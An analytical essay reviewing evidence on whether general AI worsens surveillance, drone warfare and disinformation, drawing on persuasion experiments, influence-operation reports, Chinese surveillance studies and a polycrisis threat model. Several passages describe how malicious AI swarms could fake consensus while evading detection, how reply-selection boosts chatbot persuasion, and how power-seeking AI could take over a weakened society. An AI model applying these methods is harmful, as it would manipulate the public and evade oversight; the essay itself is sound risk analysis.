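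People who expect more from AGI can reply that greater machine intelligence reduces the number of weapons an army needs. If better guidance raises the share of drones that hit their targets from 20% to 60%, the same number of drones does three times as much damage. Narrow AI has already made jamming a weaker defense without any increase in explosives.

Counter-drone technology can make even the best drones in Ukraine obsolete within a few weeks, according to Army Technology. The Australian Army Research Centre lists the ability to design, manufacture and adapt such systems quickly among the main factors that determine success in battle. An army that takes six weeks to answer a new kind of jammer may spend most of that time building drones that no longer work. If an AGI cut the delay to one week, the army's existing factories would produce many more working drones. The AGI could also look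 for substitutes for scarce parts and reorganise production around them.

Physical work would still slow AGI down. Engineers have to fly a new drone through real jamming to learn whether it works, and a new explosives plant takes time to build however good the plans are. AGI would therefore probably speed up weapons design well before it speeds up mass production, unless there are enough capable robots to do the building. The enemy might also have an AGI and use it to design better jammers.

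A government that attacks its own people would meet few of these obstacles. Demonstrators have no jammers and do not redesign their defences every few weeks. A force of 40,000 drones is far too small to conquer a continent, but it could terrorise a city. The production bottleneck therefore offers much more protection against world conquest than against massacres at home.

AI could also help people kill with biological or chemical weapons. The need for industry may offer less protection against these, because a small group might need far less industrial capacity for such an attack than for an army of drones. A model might not have to be general to help such a group, as Transformer's argument about the malicious biologist suggests.

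## Does general AI make disinformation more effective?

Shortages of batteries and explosives limit drone production but not propaganda. However, a disinformation campaign has to produce its content, deliver it to people, persuade them and change what they do, and it can fail at any of these steps.

Suppose a campaign tells 100,000 people that an election is rigged. It persuades 2% of them, and a tenth of those stay at home on polling day, so the campaign prevents 200 votes. If AI makes the content a hundred times cheaper but the same number of people see it, the campaign saves money and still prevents 200 votes. Doubling either the audience or the share of people persuaded would prevent 400.

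### Attention is scarcer than content

Russia's Internet Research Agency had plenty of content without generative AI. *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (Schroeder, Cha and colleagues, 2025) notes that during the agency's 2016 operation on Twitter, 1% of users saw 70% of its content. More posts would probably have reached the same small group. The paper also notes that researchers detected no effect on opinions or turnout, though those measures could miss the distrust the agency also wanted to spread.

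Campaigns in the United States also still have to pay to reach people. They spent $187 million promoting AI-generated advertisements in the 2026 midterm elections, more than 3,000 times as much as in the 2024 cycle, according to Deck's *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms* (2026). Software can make a video for very little money, but the campaigns spent this sum on getting people to see the advertisements.

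More convincing fakes may not help much either. KSL's *AI deepfake media can sway public opinion as effectively as real media* describes a Utah Valley University study in which deepfakes worked about as well as genuine media. A deepfake can show an event that never happened, such as a minister taking a bribe, but it is apparently no more persuasive than real footage would be.

Chatbots might help disinformation overcome people's limited attention, because a chatbot can hold someone's interest for longer than a post can and answer their objections. Coordinated fake accounts might also help, by making an opinion look so common that people take notice.

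### Persuasion by conversation

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) provides much of the best evidence on persuasion through conversation. In three experiments, 76,977 UK adults each talked with one of 19 language models. The models argued for positions the researchers had chosen, across 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with the position from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation. The researchers compared the final ratings with those of a control group that had no persuasive conversation.

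An effect of 10 percentage points therefore means the average rating was 10 points higher than in the control group, not that 10% of people changed sides. Someone who moves from 20 to 30, for example, is still opposed.

Conversations of about nine minutes had an average effect of 9.4 points across the study's conditions. The researchers also varied the model, its training, its instructions and the information it had about the participant.

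| Change | Added effect, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| A conversation instead of a 200-word message | 2.9 (GPT-4o) or 3.6 (GPT-4.5) |
| Ten times as much computing power in the model's initial training | 1.6 |
| The March 2025 version of GPT-4o instead of the August 2024 version | 3.5 |
| Choosing each reply for its predicted persuasiveness, in open models | 2.3 |
| The same method in commercial models | 0.6 |
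| Training open models to copy persuasive conversations | 0.3, not statistically significant |
| An instruction to use facts and evidence | 2.3 |
| Personalisation | 0.4 |

Larger models were only slightly more persuasive. The researchers' estimate implies that a model with 100 times the computing power of the leading models of the time would be only 3.2 points more persuasive. The two versions of GPT-4o differed by more than that. They were probably the same size, so the difference presumably came from OpenAI's later training.

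The researchers trained a second model to predict how much each reply would change the participant's mind. At every turn, the chatbot drafted at least 12 replies and sent the one predicted to be most persuasive. This raised a small open model's persuasive effect from about 6 points to about 9, roughly level with the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. A propaganda office could therefore build a strongly persuasive chatbot without needing access to the most capable models or having to get past their developers' safeguards.

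Instructions mattered about as much. A model told to present facts and evidence moved opinion by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for one told only to be as persuasive as it could, a difference the paper's abstract reports as a 27% improvement. Some techniques from the psychology of persuasion, including moral reframing (arguing from the listener's own values), did worse than simply telling the model to be persuasive.

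More surprisingly, personalising messages made them only slightly more persuasive. Hackenburg and colleagues gave models the participant's initial opinion and the reasons for it, and in some versions nine further details such as age and party. No version added as much as one point. Brundage and colleagues expected AI to make tailored messages cheap to produce, and many people fear that tailoring will make propaganda irresistible, but the experiment gives little support to the idea that knowing more about people makes arguments much more persuasive. A state with years of someone's private messages might do better, and personal data can also help a propagandist decide whom to contact.

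#### Persuasion and accuracy

The models seem to have persuaded people largely by giving them a lot of information. Each additional checkable claim was associated with another 0.3 points of persuasion, and the number of claims explained 44% of the variation in effects between conditions.

An automated checker rated 81% of about 466,000 claims by the models as accurate, and its ratings broadly agreed with those of professional fact-checkers. But the methods that made models more persuasive tended to make them less accurate. When the researchers told the March 2025 version of GPT-4o to use facts, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions.

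The persuasion does not appear to have come from the false claims. When the researchers told one model to make information up, it made more false claims but did not become more persuasive. Accuracy likely dropped because a model that has to supply 25 facts in a few minutes runs out of good ones. Most of these errors are not strictly disinformation, because nobody intended to deceive, but they still leave the listener misinformed.

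The researchers also estimated that combining the most effective methods would move opinion by 15.9 points on average, and by 26.5 points among people who had initially disagreed. Such a conversation contained about 22 checkable claims, of which 30% were inaccurate. The listener would hear six or seven inaccurate claims, compared with about one in an average conversation.

A month after talking to GPT-4o, participants still showed between 36% and 42% of the initial shift, so a shift of 10 points would shrink to about 4.

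#### Voters in three countries

Chatbots also shifted people's views of candidates, though less in the United States. In *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025) had chatbots argue for one of the two leading candidates in the 2024 American presidential election and the 2025 Canadian and Polish elections. A fourth experiment was about a Massachusetts ballot measure on psychedelics.

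Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters* reports that voters in all three countries moved toward the candidate they had liked less. In the United States, about six minutes with a chatbot that supported Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points toward her, according to Bailey and Torres (2025) in *AI Chatbots Are Reshaping Political Persuasion*. Roughly a third of the effect across the experiments remained more than a month later. If that held for the Trump voters, about 1.3 points remained.

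In *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, a commentary on both studies, Vargiu and Nai (2025) point out that these chatbots, too, sometimes got facts wrong, especially when arguing for right-wing positions.

The effects on voters were larger than those researchers usually find for video advertisements. Such comparisons are rough when the advertisements were tested in older experiments with different people, so *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) compared newer models directly with standard campaign advertisements. It concluded that AI can be "a powerful alternative for persuasion".

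#### From the experiment to a campaign

Participants in Lin and colleagues' study knew that the AI would try to persuade them, and Nature Asia (2025) cautions that the effects might not carry over to real politics. Hackenburg and colleagues paid participants a fixed fee, which people could keep even if they left after two exchanges. Participants stayed for seven on average, so they seem to have found the conversations interesting, but they had already agreed to take part in a study.

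Suppose a campaign invites a million voters to discuss an issue with a chatbot, and 2% accept. If the conversations shift those voters' views by 10 points, the average shift across everyone invited is 0.2 points, falling to less than 0.1 after a month. An advertisement that reached 60% of the same million voters and moved them by half a point would have a larger immediate effect of 0.3 points.

Someone who asks a chatbot about recipes and rent every day already gives it the attention that a political campaign would otherwise have to buy. A company or government that controlled the chatbot could bring politics into those conversations without having to recruit anyone to take part. This is close to Amodei's fear about years of daily contact, which a nine-minute experiment cannot test.

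### Fake crowds

People who ignore a political argument may still care what everyone around them seems to think. Schroeder, Cha and colleagues argue that groups of AI agents could exploit this by imitating a public consensus. They define a malicious AI swarm as a set of agents that have lasting identities and memories and pursue a shared goal while varying what they write. The agents also adapt as people respond, need little human oversight and can work across platforms.

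Such a swarm might begin by mapping an online community and joining it under invented names. The agents would pick up the local slang, chat about ordinary things and gain followers. Later, they would introduce the same claim in different words and like one another's posts. Other agents could do this in groups with opposing politics, so the claim would appear to have support on every side. Real members would start repeating it, and the swarm would drop the versions that failed and spread the ones that worked. Older detection systems look for accounts that behave alike, so they might miss agents that write differently and post at different times.

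Agreement is persuasive because people usually treat each person's view as independent evidence. Suppose a reader thinks a rumour about contaminated water is as likely to be true as false, and that any neighbour is twice as likely to repeat it if it is true. Five neighbours who judge the matter independently would raise the odds to 32 to 1, or a probability of 97%. If one operator runs five accounts that repeat the rumour, a reader who takes them for five independent neighbours will reach the same 97%. Together, the accounts should count for no more than a single neighbour, which would give odds of 2 to 1, or 67%, and they may deserve no weight at all.

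Disinformation may also be more effective when people don't know that AI wrote it. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), a survey of the research, notes that labelling arguments as AI-generated can make them less persuasive.

Researchers have observed parts of this mechanism in use. A pro-Kremlin network called Pravda copies articles across hundreds of websites that attract few human readers, apparently so that language models will be trained on them. In another state-backed campaign, operators published more articles after adopting AI, and a survey experiment detected no loss of credibility. Schroeder, Lutscher and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms*, cite that campaign but find no clear evidence so far that fully autonomous swarms are running influence operations at scale. They expect mixed teams to come first, in which people provide strategy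 and local knowledge while AI produces content in volume, translates it and helps maintain false identities.

That absence of evidence is only mildly reassuring, because a well-made swarm would be hard to find. But the most important step, in which a fabricated consensus changes what a real community believes, is still a prediction. The 2025 paper describes its routes to harm as conditional on how platforms rank content and make money.

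A swarm might not have to reach many people directly. An estimated 36% of people in the International Telecommunication Union's Africa region used the internet in 2025, and radio is the most widely used news source in the 38 African countries that Afrobarometer surveyed. Schroeder, Lutscher and colleagues point out that the people online include many journalists, officials, teachers and religious leaders. A radio presenter who mistakes a swarm for public opinion could pass its message to listeners who have never been online and would have no suspicious account to inspect.

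### Evidence from elections and influence operations

In *Don't Panic (Yet)*, Simon and Altay (2025) think people have overestimated generative AI's influence on election outcomes. Many prominent people had predicted a flood of AI misinformation for 2024, but Simon and Altay reviewed the evidence from that year and concluded that the predicted effects did not appear and that traditional sources of influence mattered far more. Many election deepfakes were not deceptive. One example in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes* is a Californian candidate with laryngitis who openly used a cloned voice to greet voters.

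This is strong evidence against the expectation that cheap fakes would overturn elections. It is weaker evidence about persuasion through conversation, because the 2024 elections came before the two large persuasion studies and involved little use of chatbots built to persuade. An effect of half a point would also be hard to notice in an election result, but it could decide a close race.

Developers' reports on influence operations mostly support Simon and Altay. In May 2024, OpenAI described five operations that had used its models, two from Russia and one each from China, Iran and Israel. Dark Reading's *OpenAI Disrupts 5 AI-Powered, State-Backed Influence Ops* (2024) reports that none scored above 2 on the Breakout Scale. The scale runs from 1, for content that stays within one community or platform, to 6, for content that provokes a policy response or violence.

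Two years later, the results were similar. OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026) describes an operation, probably from China, that tried to use Americans' worries about energy prices to turn them against data centres. The company found "no evidence of meaningful breakout beyond its own activity". In August, OpenAI banned Russian accounts that were promoting a supposed institute of experts. According to Security Affairs' *OpenAI banned Russian ChatGPT accounts backing covert influence operation*, the AI wrote the promotional material, while the institute's website used other material, including copied academic work.

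An Iranian operation in 2026 got further, because legitimate news outlets published some of its work. *LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms* (Ahmed, 2026) describes how operatives used ChatGPT to invent seven reporters and tried to place almost 100 fabricated stories in small and medium-sized outlets. Publication partly solved the problem of getting attention, since a newspaper already has readers who trust it. It is unclear how many people read or believed the stories.

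Like the surveillance cases Anthropic reported, these reports cover only misuse that a company detected on its own models. If the most skilled operators are also the best at hiding, the reports will make influence operations look weaker than they are.

The 2026 midterms should have been a better test than 2024, given how much campaigns spent. Republican-affiliated groups produced 90% of the AI-generated advertisements, and more than 70% of AI campaign videos carried no disclosure (Rogelberg, 2026, *Political campaigns have poured $137 million on AI-made ads*). Republicans then lost heavily. James Talarico, one of the candidates deepfakes targeted most, won the Senate race in Texas (Javaid, 2026, *AI-generated political ads didn't sway voters but they're probably not going anywhere*).

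Those results do not show whether the advertisements worked, because Republicans might have lost by more without them, or by less. No published study appears to have compared voters who saw the advertisements with similar voters who did not. Experts in Walker's *AI is making it harder to trust your own eyes this election* (2026) also worry that voters will start to doubt genuine material, a slower harm that opinion polls and vote totals would miss.

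### What generality has added so far

The clearest gain from general-purpose models is dialogue. They can answer a stranger's objections on any of 707 issues, which a narrow program built to copy slogans could not do. They also make it easier to work in foreign languages, although Schroeder, Lutscher and colleagues expect gaps in training data to limit this for African languages. Finally, they help people sustain an operation, as when the Iranian operatives maintained seven invented reporters across dozens of stories.

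Making models larger and more capable has added less to persuasion itself. A small model with the right training matched a much larger one, which fits Transformer's suggestion that a specialised system might become good at persuasion without being AGI. If AGI makes disinformation much more effective, it will probably do so by running whole campaigns, which the persuasion experiments did not test.

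The experiments also do not establish that AI persuades better than skilled people. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that it could surpass even elite human persuaders because it can produce so much information so quickly, but they did not compare the two. A fair test would randomly assign voters to a language model or an experienced canvasser, and give both persuaders the same time and fact sheets. Each would try to get voters to do something that required money or effort, and researchers would check months later whether they had done it. The results would include everyone who refused to talk.

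If the model clearly beat the best canvassers in such a test, the result would contradict Narayanan and Kapoor, who expect AI to have no meaningful advantage over trained people. A draw would also matter, because a campaign with enough computing power could run a million copies of the model, while no campaign can hire a million excellent canvassers.

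## Do the harms make one another worse?

Even if AGI makes surveillance, weapons and disinformation each more harmful, claim B holds only if they also make one another worse.

Bales (2025), in *A polycrisis threat model for AI*, gives a precise version of this condition. A polycrisis is a set of crises that interact, and Bales requires the harms together to do much more damage than the sum of what each would do in isolation. For surveillance (S), weapons (W) and disinformation (D), compounding means that:

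H(S, W, D) > H(S) + H(W) + H(D)

H(S, W, D) is the combined harm from surveillance, weapons and disinformation, and H(S) is the harm surveillance would do if it did not interact with the other two. Under the formula, the harms compound if the combined harm exceeds the sum of the separate harms by any amount, whereas Bales is looking for a large excess.

Suppose the secret police trace a journalist through her phone and kill her with a drone. She would have lived if they had lacked either the surveillance or the drone, so her death counts toward the excess, not toward H(S) or H(W). An assessor who counted it under both surveillance and weapons would overstate the separate harms and understate the compounding.

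Showing that two of the harms make each other worse does not prove claim B. Suppose each harm does 20 units of damage alone. Surveillance and weapons together add 10 units, and surveillance and disinformation add 5. But weapons and disinformation together reduce the damage by 20, because a government whose propaganda works shoots fewer people. The total is 55, less than the 60 the harms would do separately, even though two of the three pairs add damage.

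AGI could make the harms worsen one another more, even without creating new links between them. Suppose three harms do 10 units of damage each, and each pair adds 2 more, for a total of 36. If the extra damage from a pair is proportional to the product of the two harms, doubling all three harms quadruples each pair's extra damage to 8. The total becomes 84, which is more than double. Real links may not behave this way, since a drone force that already has more targets than drones to attack them gains little when surveillance finds more.

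### How harms could weaken a society

Bales does not try to prove that a polycrisis will happen. He wants to show that it is plausible enough to investigate, much as NASA studies how a space mission could fail. He makes three assumptions about the coming decades:

- Many governments, companies and other institutions share power, so no single actor can ignore the united opposition of the rest of the world.
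- AI speeds up change, but people can still keep up with the help of AI tools and more agile institutions.
- No AI agent pursues its goals without limit, like the machine that turns everything into paperclips.

Within those limits, he assumes that AI matches or outperforms people at more and more tasks and becomes central to the economy, armies and research. His model therefore doesn't depend on Amodei's runaway leader or Yudkowsky's uncontrollable superintelligence, and people who doubt both can still take it seriously.

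Bales finds four ways in which harms would leave a society less able to deal with problems in general. He mostly avoids tracing how each harm leads to the next.

Unemployment and inequality could undermine the social contract. Bales draws on work by Peter Turchin and by Daron Acemoglu and Simon Johnson, who describe how rising inequality makes more people compete for a place in the elite. Some of those who fail try to overthrow the elite, with support from others who have fallen behind. The resulting conflict weakens the state and can include coup attempts.

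Harms could also exhaust a society's capacity to respond. A government dealing with cyberattacks and new biological weapons has less money and fewer staff for everything else. During the worst periods of Covid, for example, Britain's health system had little spare capacity. People who live through one disaster after another may stop believing they can do anything about the next.

Elites might fail to act because their money protects them. If an accident shuts a public hospital, for example, people who can pay for a private one may hardly notice, so they would have little reason to fix the problem even though they have the most power to do so.

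Finally, disinformation could leave people misinformed, distrustful and divided into groups that believe different things. They would find it harder to agree on what was wrong, let alone on what to do about it.

Only two of these mechanisms start from surveillance, weapons or disinformation. Weapons help to exhaust capacity, and disinformation damages public knowledge. The other two start from inequality, and surveillance plays no direct part in any of the four. Bales's argument is therefore stronger for AI harms in general than for these three.

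The mechanisms can also form loops. In one of Bales's examples, disinformation damages the way society functions, which raises unemployment, which in turn alienates people and makes them easier to deceive. The total damage depends on how quickly the damage shrinks from one round to the next. If each round does half as much damage as the one before, the total is twice the damage of the first round, but if each does nine-tenths as much, the total is ten times the first. Bales doesn't estimate this rate, so the loop could add little to the harm or account for most of it.

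#### Three routes to catastrophe

Bales describes three ways interacting harms could lead to existential catastrophe. Following the philosopher Toby Ord, he defines existential catastrophe as the destruction of humanity's long-term potential. Extinction and a permanent, dystopian dictatorship would both count.

Surveillance, weapons and disinformation combine most directly in the extreme concentration of power. Autonomous armies and surveillance could give autocrats unprecedented control, and disinformation could make it harder for other institutions to organise against them. Whoever had the best AI could use it to gain more power, and might keep that power for a very long time.

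On the second route, people gradually hand control to AI. Groups that let AI make their decisions outcompete groups that do not, until AI systems make most of the choices that shape society. Those systems might serve their owners' interests, or maximise something easy to measure, such as economic output, even when that reduces people's wellbeing. Taking control back would require cooperation, which would be difficult because society would have become bad at it.

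The third route is a takeover by AI systems that seek power. This could be easier in a polycrisis than in society as it is today, which is the case doubters often imagine. Powerful owners might already have given AI control of much of the government or army, and the public might be too divided to respond. Bales compares this to the Spanish conquest of the Americas, which some people think was easier in the south because power there was more concentrated.

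These routes go beyond Bales's three assumptions, which describe only the starting point. He calls all three speculative and does not claim that a catastrophic polycrisis is more likely than not. He deliberately focuses on how things could go wrong and discusses interactions that reduce harm mostly in footnotes. He makes a good case that harms could compound, but his paper can't settle whether the interactions that reduce harm would outweigh those that increase it.

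### Gradual collapse and combined causes

*Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) distinguishes two ways AI could cause an existential catastrophe. A decisive risk is the possibility of one abrupt event, usually caused by a superintelligence, that wipes out humanity or permanently ruins its prospects. An accumulative risk comes from smaller disruptions that gradually weaken society until some trigger causes an irreversible collapse. *The AI Risk Spectrum* makes a similar division and lists the erosion of knowledge and the concentration of power among the accumulative risks.

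Kasirzadeh illustrates the accumulative kind with a fictional scenario set in 2040. In it, fake content has made rational public debate nearly impossible, criminals break into household devices, and both democracies and autocracies watch their citizens closely. Automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025. A society might cope with any one of these problems, but in the scenario they all occur at once.

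Problems that accumulate can compound even if none of them makes another worse. Suppose a reservoir can hold 50 units of water and three rivers each bring 20. The reservoir can hold the water from any two rivers, but all three together make it overflow and flood the town below. In the formula, each river's separate harm is zero, and their joint harm is the damage from the flood.

Public trust or the courts might have a breaking point of this kind. To know whether a society was near it, we would need some idea of how much strain the society could bear, and Kasirzadeh leaves that question to other work. She also accepts that societies can partly recover between shocks, so the strain may never build up enough to reach a breaking point.

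*An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) divides the dangers by source: malicious use, competitive pressure, failures inside organisations, and AI systems that escape control. These sources can overlap. A malicious ruler might give an AI ambitious goals and little supervision, conditions that also make an AI most likely to seek power for itself. Competition can push companies to deploy systems they do not fully control.

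The paper also draws on the sociologist Charles Perrow, who argued that accidents are normal in complex systems because nobody can foresee every interaction between their parts. At the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, a maintenance tag covered the lights that would have shown operators an important valve was closed. The most important interactions between AI harms may be just as hard to list in advance.

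Boaz Barak, a computer scientist at Harvard and OpenAI, thinks a combination of causes is the most likely way for the arrival of AGI to go badly. In *It’s 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?*, published in July 2026, he compares this to the First World War, which nobody intended to become a four-year global conflict.

In his sample scenario, people blame AI for job losses and data centre construction slows. Computing power runs short, so companies reserve it for their most profitable clients. A terrorist group then uses AI in a serious attack, and the US government panics and stops the general release of new models. Only the AI laboratories and the national security agencies can use the best systems. China begins its own secret programme, and eventually one side believes it has a temporary advantage and is tempted to strike first.

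Much of the damage in this story comes from reactions to earlier damage. The restrictions are meant to prevent another attack, but they also concentrate AI in fewer hands and make each country more afraid of the other. The story usefully adds to Bales's model, in which the main problem is that society responds too weakly.

Barak's guess about the most likely cause is less informative than it seems, because the combined scenario, which he calls a "hot mess", is a catch-all for any disaster without a single main cause. He also expects AI to turn out well on balance.

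### Which links have evidence behind them?

The table marks a link as observed if researchers or people with direct experience have documented it, as plausible if it makes sense but lacks good evidence, and as contradicted if the best evidence points the other way.

| Link | Status |
|---|---|
| Surveillance supplies targets for arrest or attack | Observed |
| Personal data makes messages more persuasive | Mostly contradicted |
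| Personal data helps propagandists choose whom to approach | Plausible |
| Force silences people who expose lies | Silencing observed; effect on public belief plausible |
| Disinformation hides abuse | Concealment observed; effect on resistance plausible |
| Unrest leads governments to buy more surveillance | Observed in China |
| More surveillance leads to more unrest | Contradicted in China |
| Surveillance reduces the use of open violence | Plausible |

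#### From surveillance to force

Israeli officers who used Lavender in Gaza said it turned intelligence records into a list of people to bomb. In *To Repress or to Co-opt?*, Xu (2020) measured a less violent link between surveillance and repression in China. Xu argues that dictators struggle to identify their most determined opponents because people who fear arrest hide their opinions, so governments try to keep the whole population content with welfare and public services. Better surveillance lets them arrest those opponents instead, which is cheaper.

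Xu tested this theory on the Golden Shield Project, a police surveillance system that China's Ministry of Public Security proposed in 1998. The first phase connected population databases to identity checks in places such as hotels, internet cafés and railway stations. If a blacklisted petitioner booked a ticket to Beijing, the system alerted the local police, who could stop the journey. The second phase added street cameras.

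Counties completed the system at different times, so Xu could compare changes in counties with it to changes over the same period in counties without it. This method, called difference-in-differences, removes the effect of fixed differences between the two groups. It assumes that both groups would have followed the same trend without the system.

The spending data covered about 2,860 counties between 1994 and 2007. The first phase raised local spending on police, prosecutors and courts by 4% to 12%, depending on the method. In one comparison, security spending per county was about 29 million yuan higher than it would otherwise have been, and welfare spending was about 31 million yuan lower, so people the police never arrested may also have been worse off.

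For the second phase, Xu used records of 4,531 political detentions between 2006 and 2017. Counties with the new cameras detained about 0.1 more people a year than other counties. The average was only 0.13 a year, so Xu describes this as almost doubling the number of political prisoners. Across all 660 pilot counties, the increase comes to about 63 more recorded detentions a year, though the records are incomplete.

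The evidence that surveillance caused these arrests is fairly good. Past arrests did not predict which counties got the cameras, and before the last wave of pilot counties got them, detentions there had followed almost the same trend as elsewhere. But the gap had closed by 2017. The police may have already arrested most of the dissidents, or the dissidents may have learned to hide. Chen and Zhan (2025) argue in *Does Digital Surveillance Boost Citizen Compliance?* that surveillance also has less effect on ordinary obedience over time, as people get used to it and reassess the risk of disobeying.

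Surveillance still leads to force only when people act on the information, as Lian argues, and those people are hard to supervise. The Population Studies and Training Center's *Preventing Collective Action Through Digital Surveillance* (2026) describes Han Zhang's work on this problem. Rulers have struggled to check whether local police and neighbourhood workers were really patrolling. An AGI could compare each officer's reports with camera footage and phone records to identify who was avoiding the work. That would strengthen the link between surveillance and force even if the AGI found no more dissidents than existing software does.

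#### From surveillance to persuasion

Personal data seems to help propaganda much less, since personalising messages barely made them more persuasive in Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments. Detailed files on people may be more useful for choosing whom to approach, or for blackmail, which Bales mentions as a danger of both cyberattacks and surveillance. For example, a state that knows about an editor's secret debts may be able to stop a story that would expose its lies, even if the editor doesn't believe them.

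#### Force, lies and concealment

Governments can also use force to protect their lies. In Xu's data, 82% of the detentions related to political offences such as association, speech and spreading information. People detained for such offences are often those who might expose official lies. Xu did not test whether the public believed the government more after the arrests, and an arrest can also draw attention to what the prisoner said.

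Propaganda can in turn protect the people who use force. Guo and Kostka, in *Knowing Is Disturbing*, write that authoritarian governments largely conceal digital surveillance and censorship, and that state propaganda makes these controls seem normal. They studied how citizens respond emotionally when they learn more about the controls. The title suggests that people find the knowledge disturbing, which might be why a government would hide it. It is harder to say how much resistance the concealment prevents, because some people who learn the truth will be angry but others will be too frightened to act.

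A single system can combine surveillance, cyberattacks and disinformation. According to Xu, some Golden Shield tools could trace the author of a sensitive post, attack websites and insert fabricated posts into online discussions. China built such tools without AGI. AGI might let one official run all of them, along with the arrests and the cover story, which now requires separate offices to share files and agree on what to do.

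### Unrest and facial recognition in China

Kasirzadeh describes a loop in which governments increase surveillance, citizens resist, and governments respond with more surveillance. In *AI-tocracy* (2023), Beraja, Kao and colleagues provide evidence on both halves of this loop. They matched reports of 9,267 protests, political demands and threats in China between 2014 and 2020 with contracts between local security agencies and facial recognition companies. They then compared changes across prefectures, administrative areas that usually contain several counties.

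They found that unrest led to more surveillance. When unrest rose by one standard deviation (a measure of how much a figure typically varies), or roughly 18 incidents, facial recognition purchases rose by about 0.20 standard deviations in the next quarter, or roughly 0.7 contracts. The average prefecture signed 1.7 contracts a quarter in that period.

Rapid economic growth or some other factor might have caused both the unrest and the purchases. The researchers therefore also estimated the effect using only the variation in unrest predicted by local weather and by unrest elsewhere in China on the same day. These estimates were larger, at about 0.35 to 0.38 standard deviations.

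The evidence did not show the other half of the loop. Weather that usually encourages unrest had about a quarter less effect where security agencies had one standard deviation more facial recognition technology. A similar increase in the combined stock of software and high-resolution cameras cut the effect by about half. The first estimate is imprecise, and its simplest version narrowly misses the usual threshold for statistical significance. But AI bought by other public bodies showed no such effect, so the result is less likely to merely reflect better-run local governments.

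In these data, surveillance suppressed unrest. People may have been just as angry but less able to show it, in which case the government only postponed the trouble. The study also relies on incidents that reached the news, although the researchers argue that Chinese censors have generally not targeted this kind of local unrest.

Beraja and colleagues found a different loop, in which repression helped pay for better AI and the AI made it easier to repress people with fewer new police. Companies that won security contracts after unrest produced about 49% more software within two years, including software for commercial customers. They also became three times as likely to start exporting. Police forces that bought the technology hired fewer officers a year later, and a larger share of their recruits worked at desks. The researchers do not think China's stability depends mainly on AI, but they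 show how AI can contribute to it.

This is good evidence that surveillance can reinforce itself. But Claim B is true only if surveillance, weapons and disinformation reinforce one another, and the study supports this only indirectly. If a false rumour causes a riot, the police will probably respond by buying more surveillance technology, so disinformation could increase surveillance even when the government did not spread it.

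The results for cameras come closest to the pattern in the formula. Cameras alone did not detectably suppress unrest, but facial recognition appeared to work better when the police also had cameras. Researchers could look for the same pattern across different harms by comparing places that had AI surveillance, AI propaganda, both or neither. None of the studies described here makes that comparison.

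### Interactions that reduce harm

Surveillance may replace some violence. Xu suggests that a government that can stop organisers early needs less violent repression later and relies less on its army to stay in power. If cameras prevent a massacre, surveillance and weapons could do less damage together than they would separately. But a less violent dictatorship might also last longer, so the comparison depends on how many years it covers.

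Disinformation can also weaken the government's own propaganda, because people who have learned to distrust everything they read may distrust that too. They are then harder to recruit to the government's cause, though they may also be harder for an opposition to organise.

One harm can lead to rules that reduce another. Bales gives the example of dramatic AI accidents that lead to careful regulation. A massacre by autonomous drones might likewise persuade governments to restrict general-purpose models that propagandists and secret police also use. Bales expects harmful interactions to dominate in scenarios where things go badly wrong, but this is almost true by definition and gives little indication of how likely those scenarios are.

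The harms can also limit one another. Unrest, exhausted budgets and a public that can't agree on basic facts all weaken a government. A lasting surveillance state needs a government strong enough to pay its technicians and keep its data centres running, so one country could hardly suffer the worst of both at once.

Bales accepts that AI could weaken some states and strengthen others. The harms might then fall on different populations and have little effect on one another, unless the stronger states took advantage of the weaker ones. He also suggests that a state could weaken first, allowing an authoritarian coup, and that the new rulers could then strengthen it. In that case, disinformation and economic collapse would enable surveillance and force, but the new rulers would first have to rebuild a government that the crisis had damaged.

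## Do defences and limits grow with the threat?

AGI could make surveillance, weapons and disinformation more powerful without making people less safe if protections improved just as fast. Some protections are technical, such as software that detects intruders. The rest are limits on what people may do with AI, set through contracts, laws and treaties.

### The offence-defence balance

The offence-defence balance is how easy it is to attack compared with how easy it is to defend. Researchers often measure it by comparing costs. If an attacker has to spend $3 million to overcome a defence that cost $1 million, the defender has the advantage. *How does the offense-defense balance scale?* (Garfinkel and Dafoe, 2019) points out that the balance depends on who is fighting, how, and for what. For example, a country may be hard to invade but easy to hack.

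They also ask how the balance changes when both sides invest more. This matters because AGI could give both attackers and defenders the equivalent of thousands of extra experts. In their models of ground invasions and of the search for software flaws, more investment helps the attacker at first and the defender later.

Suppose a program has 100 flaws, and an attacker can use any flaw that the defender has not also found. If the attacker finds A flaws at random and the defender finds D, the expected number of usable flaws is:

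A × (100 − D) / 100

The table gives the result when both sides find the same number.

| Flaws each side finds | Flaws only the attacker knows |
|---|---|
| 10 | 9 |
| 25 | 19 |
| 50 | 25 |
| 75 | 19 |
| 90 | 9 |
| 100 | 0 |

When attacker and defender each find only a few of a program's flaws, they rarely find the same ones, so the attacker can exploit nearly every flaw it finds. Once both find most of the flaws, the defender leaves few to exploit. An AI tool that raised both sides from finding 10 percent of the flaws to 50 percent would therefore make the program less safe, but one that raised both from 50 to 100 percent would make it secure.

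The model assumes that nobody adds new flaws, but programmers add some with almost every update, so defenders have to find them faster than they appear. It also assumes that the two sides' discoveries are unrelated, but similar AI tools may find similar flaws, which would help the defender.

A defender who finds a flaw also has to fix it on every machine. A hospital may take months to install an update, and in that time criminals can study the update to learn which flaw it fixes. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) focuses on "trailing-edge" organisations, whose cyberdefence lags behind the best. The table is too optimistic for them, because even if their software supplier found all 100 flaws, they could still be exposed until they installed the fixes.

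### Who has to succeed every time?

Defenders against engineered diseases may have to stop every attack, while attackers need to succeed only once. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites a study suggesting that attackers currently have the advantage in biosecurity and that AI may increase it. The report also warns that AI developed for defence can speed up offence.

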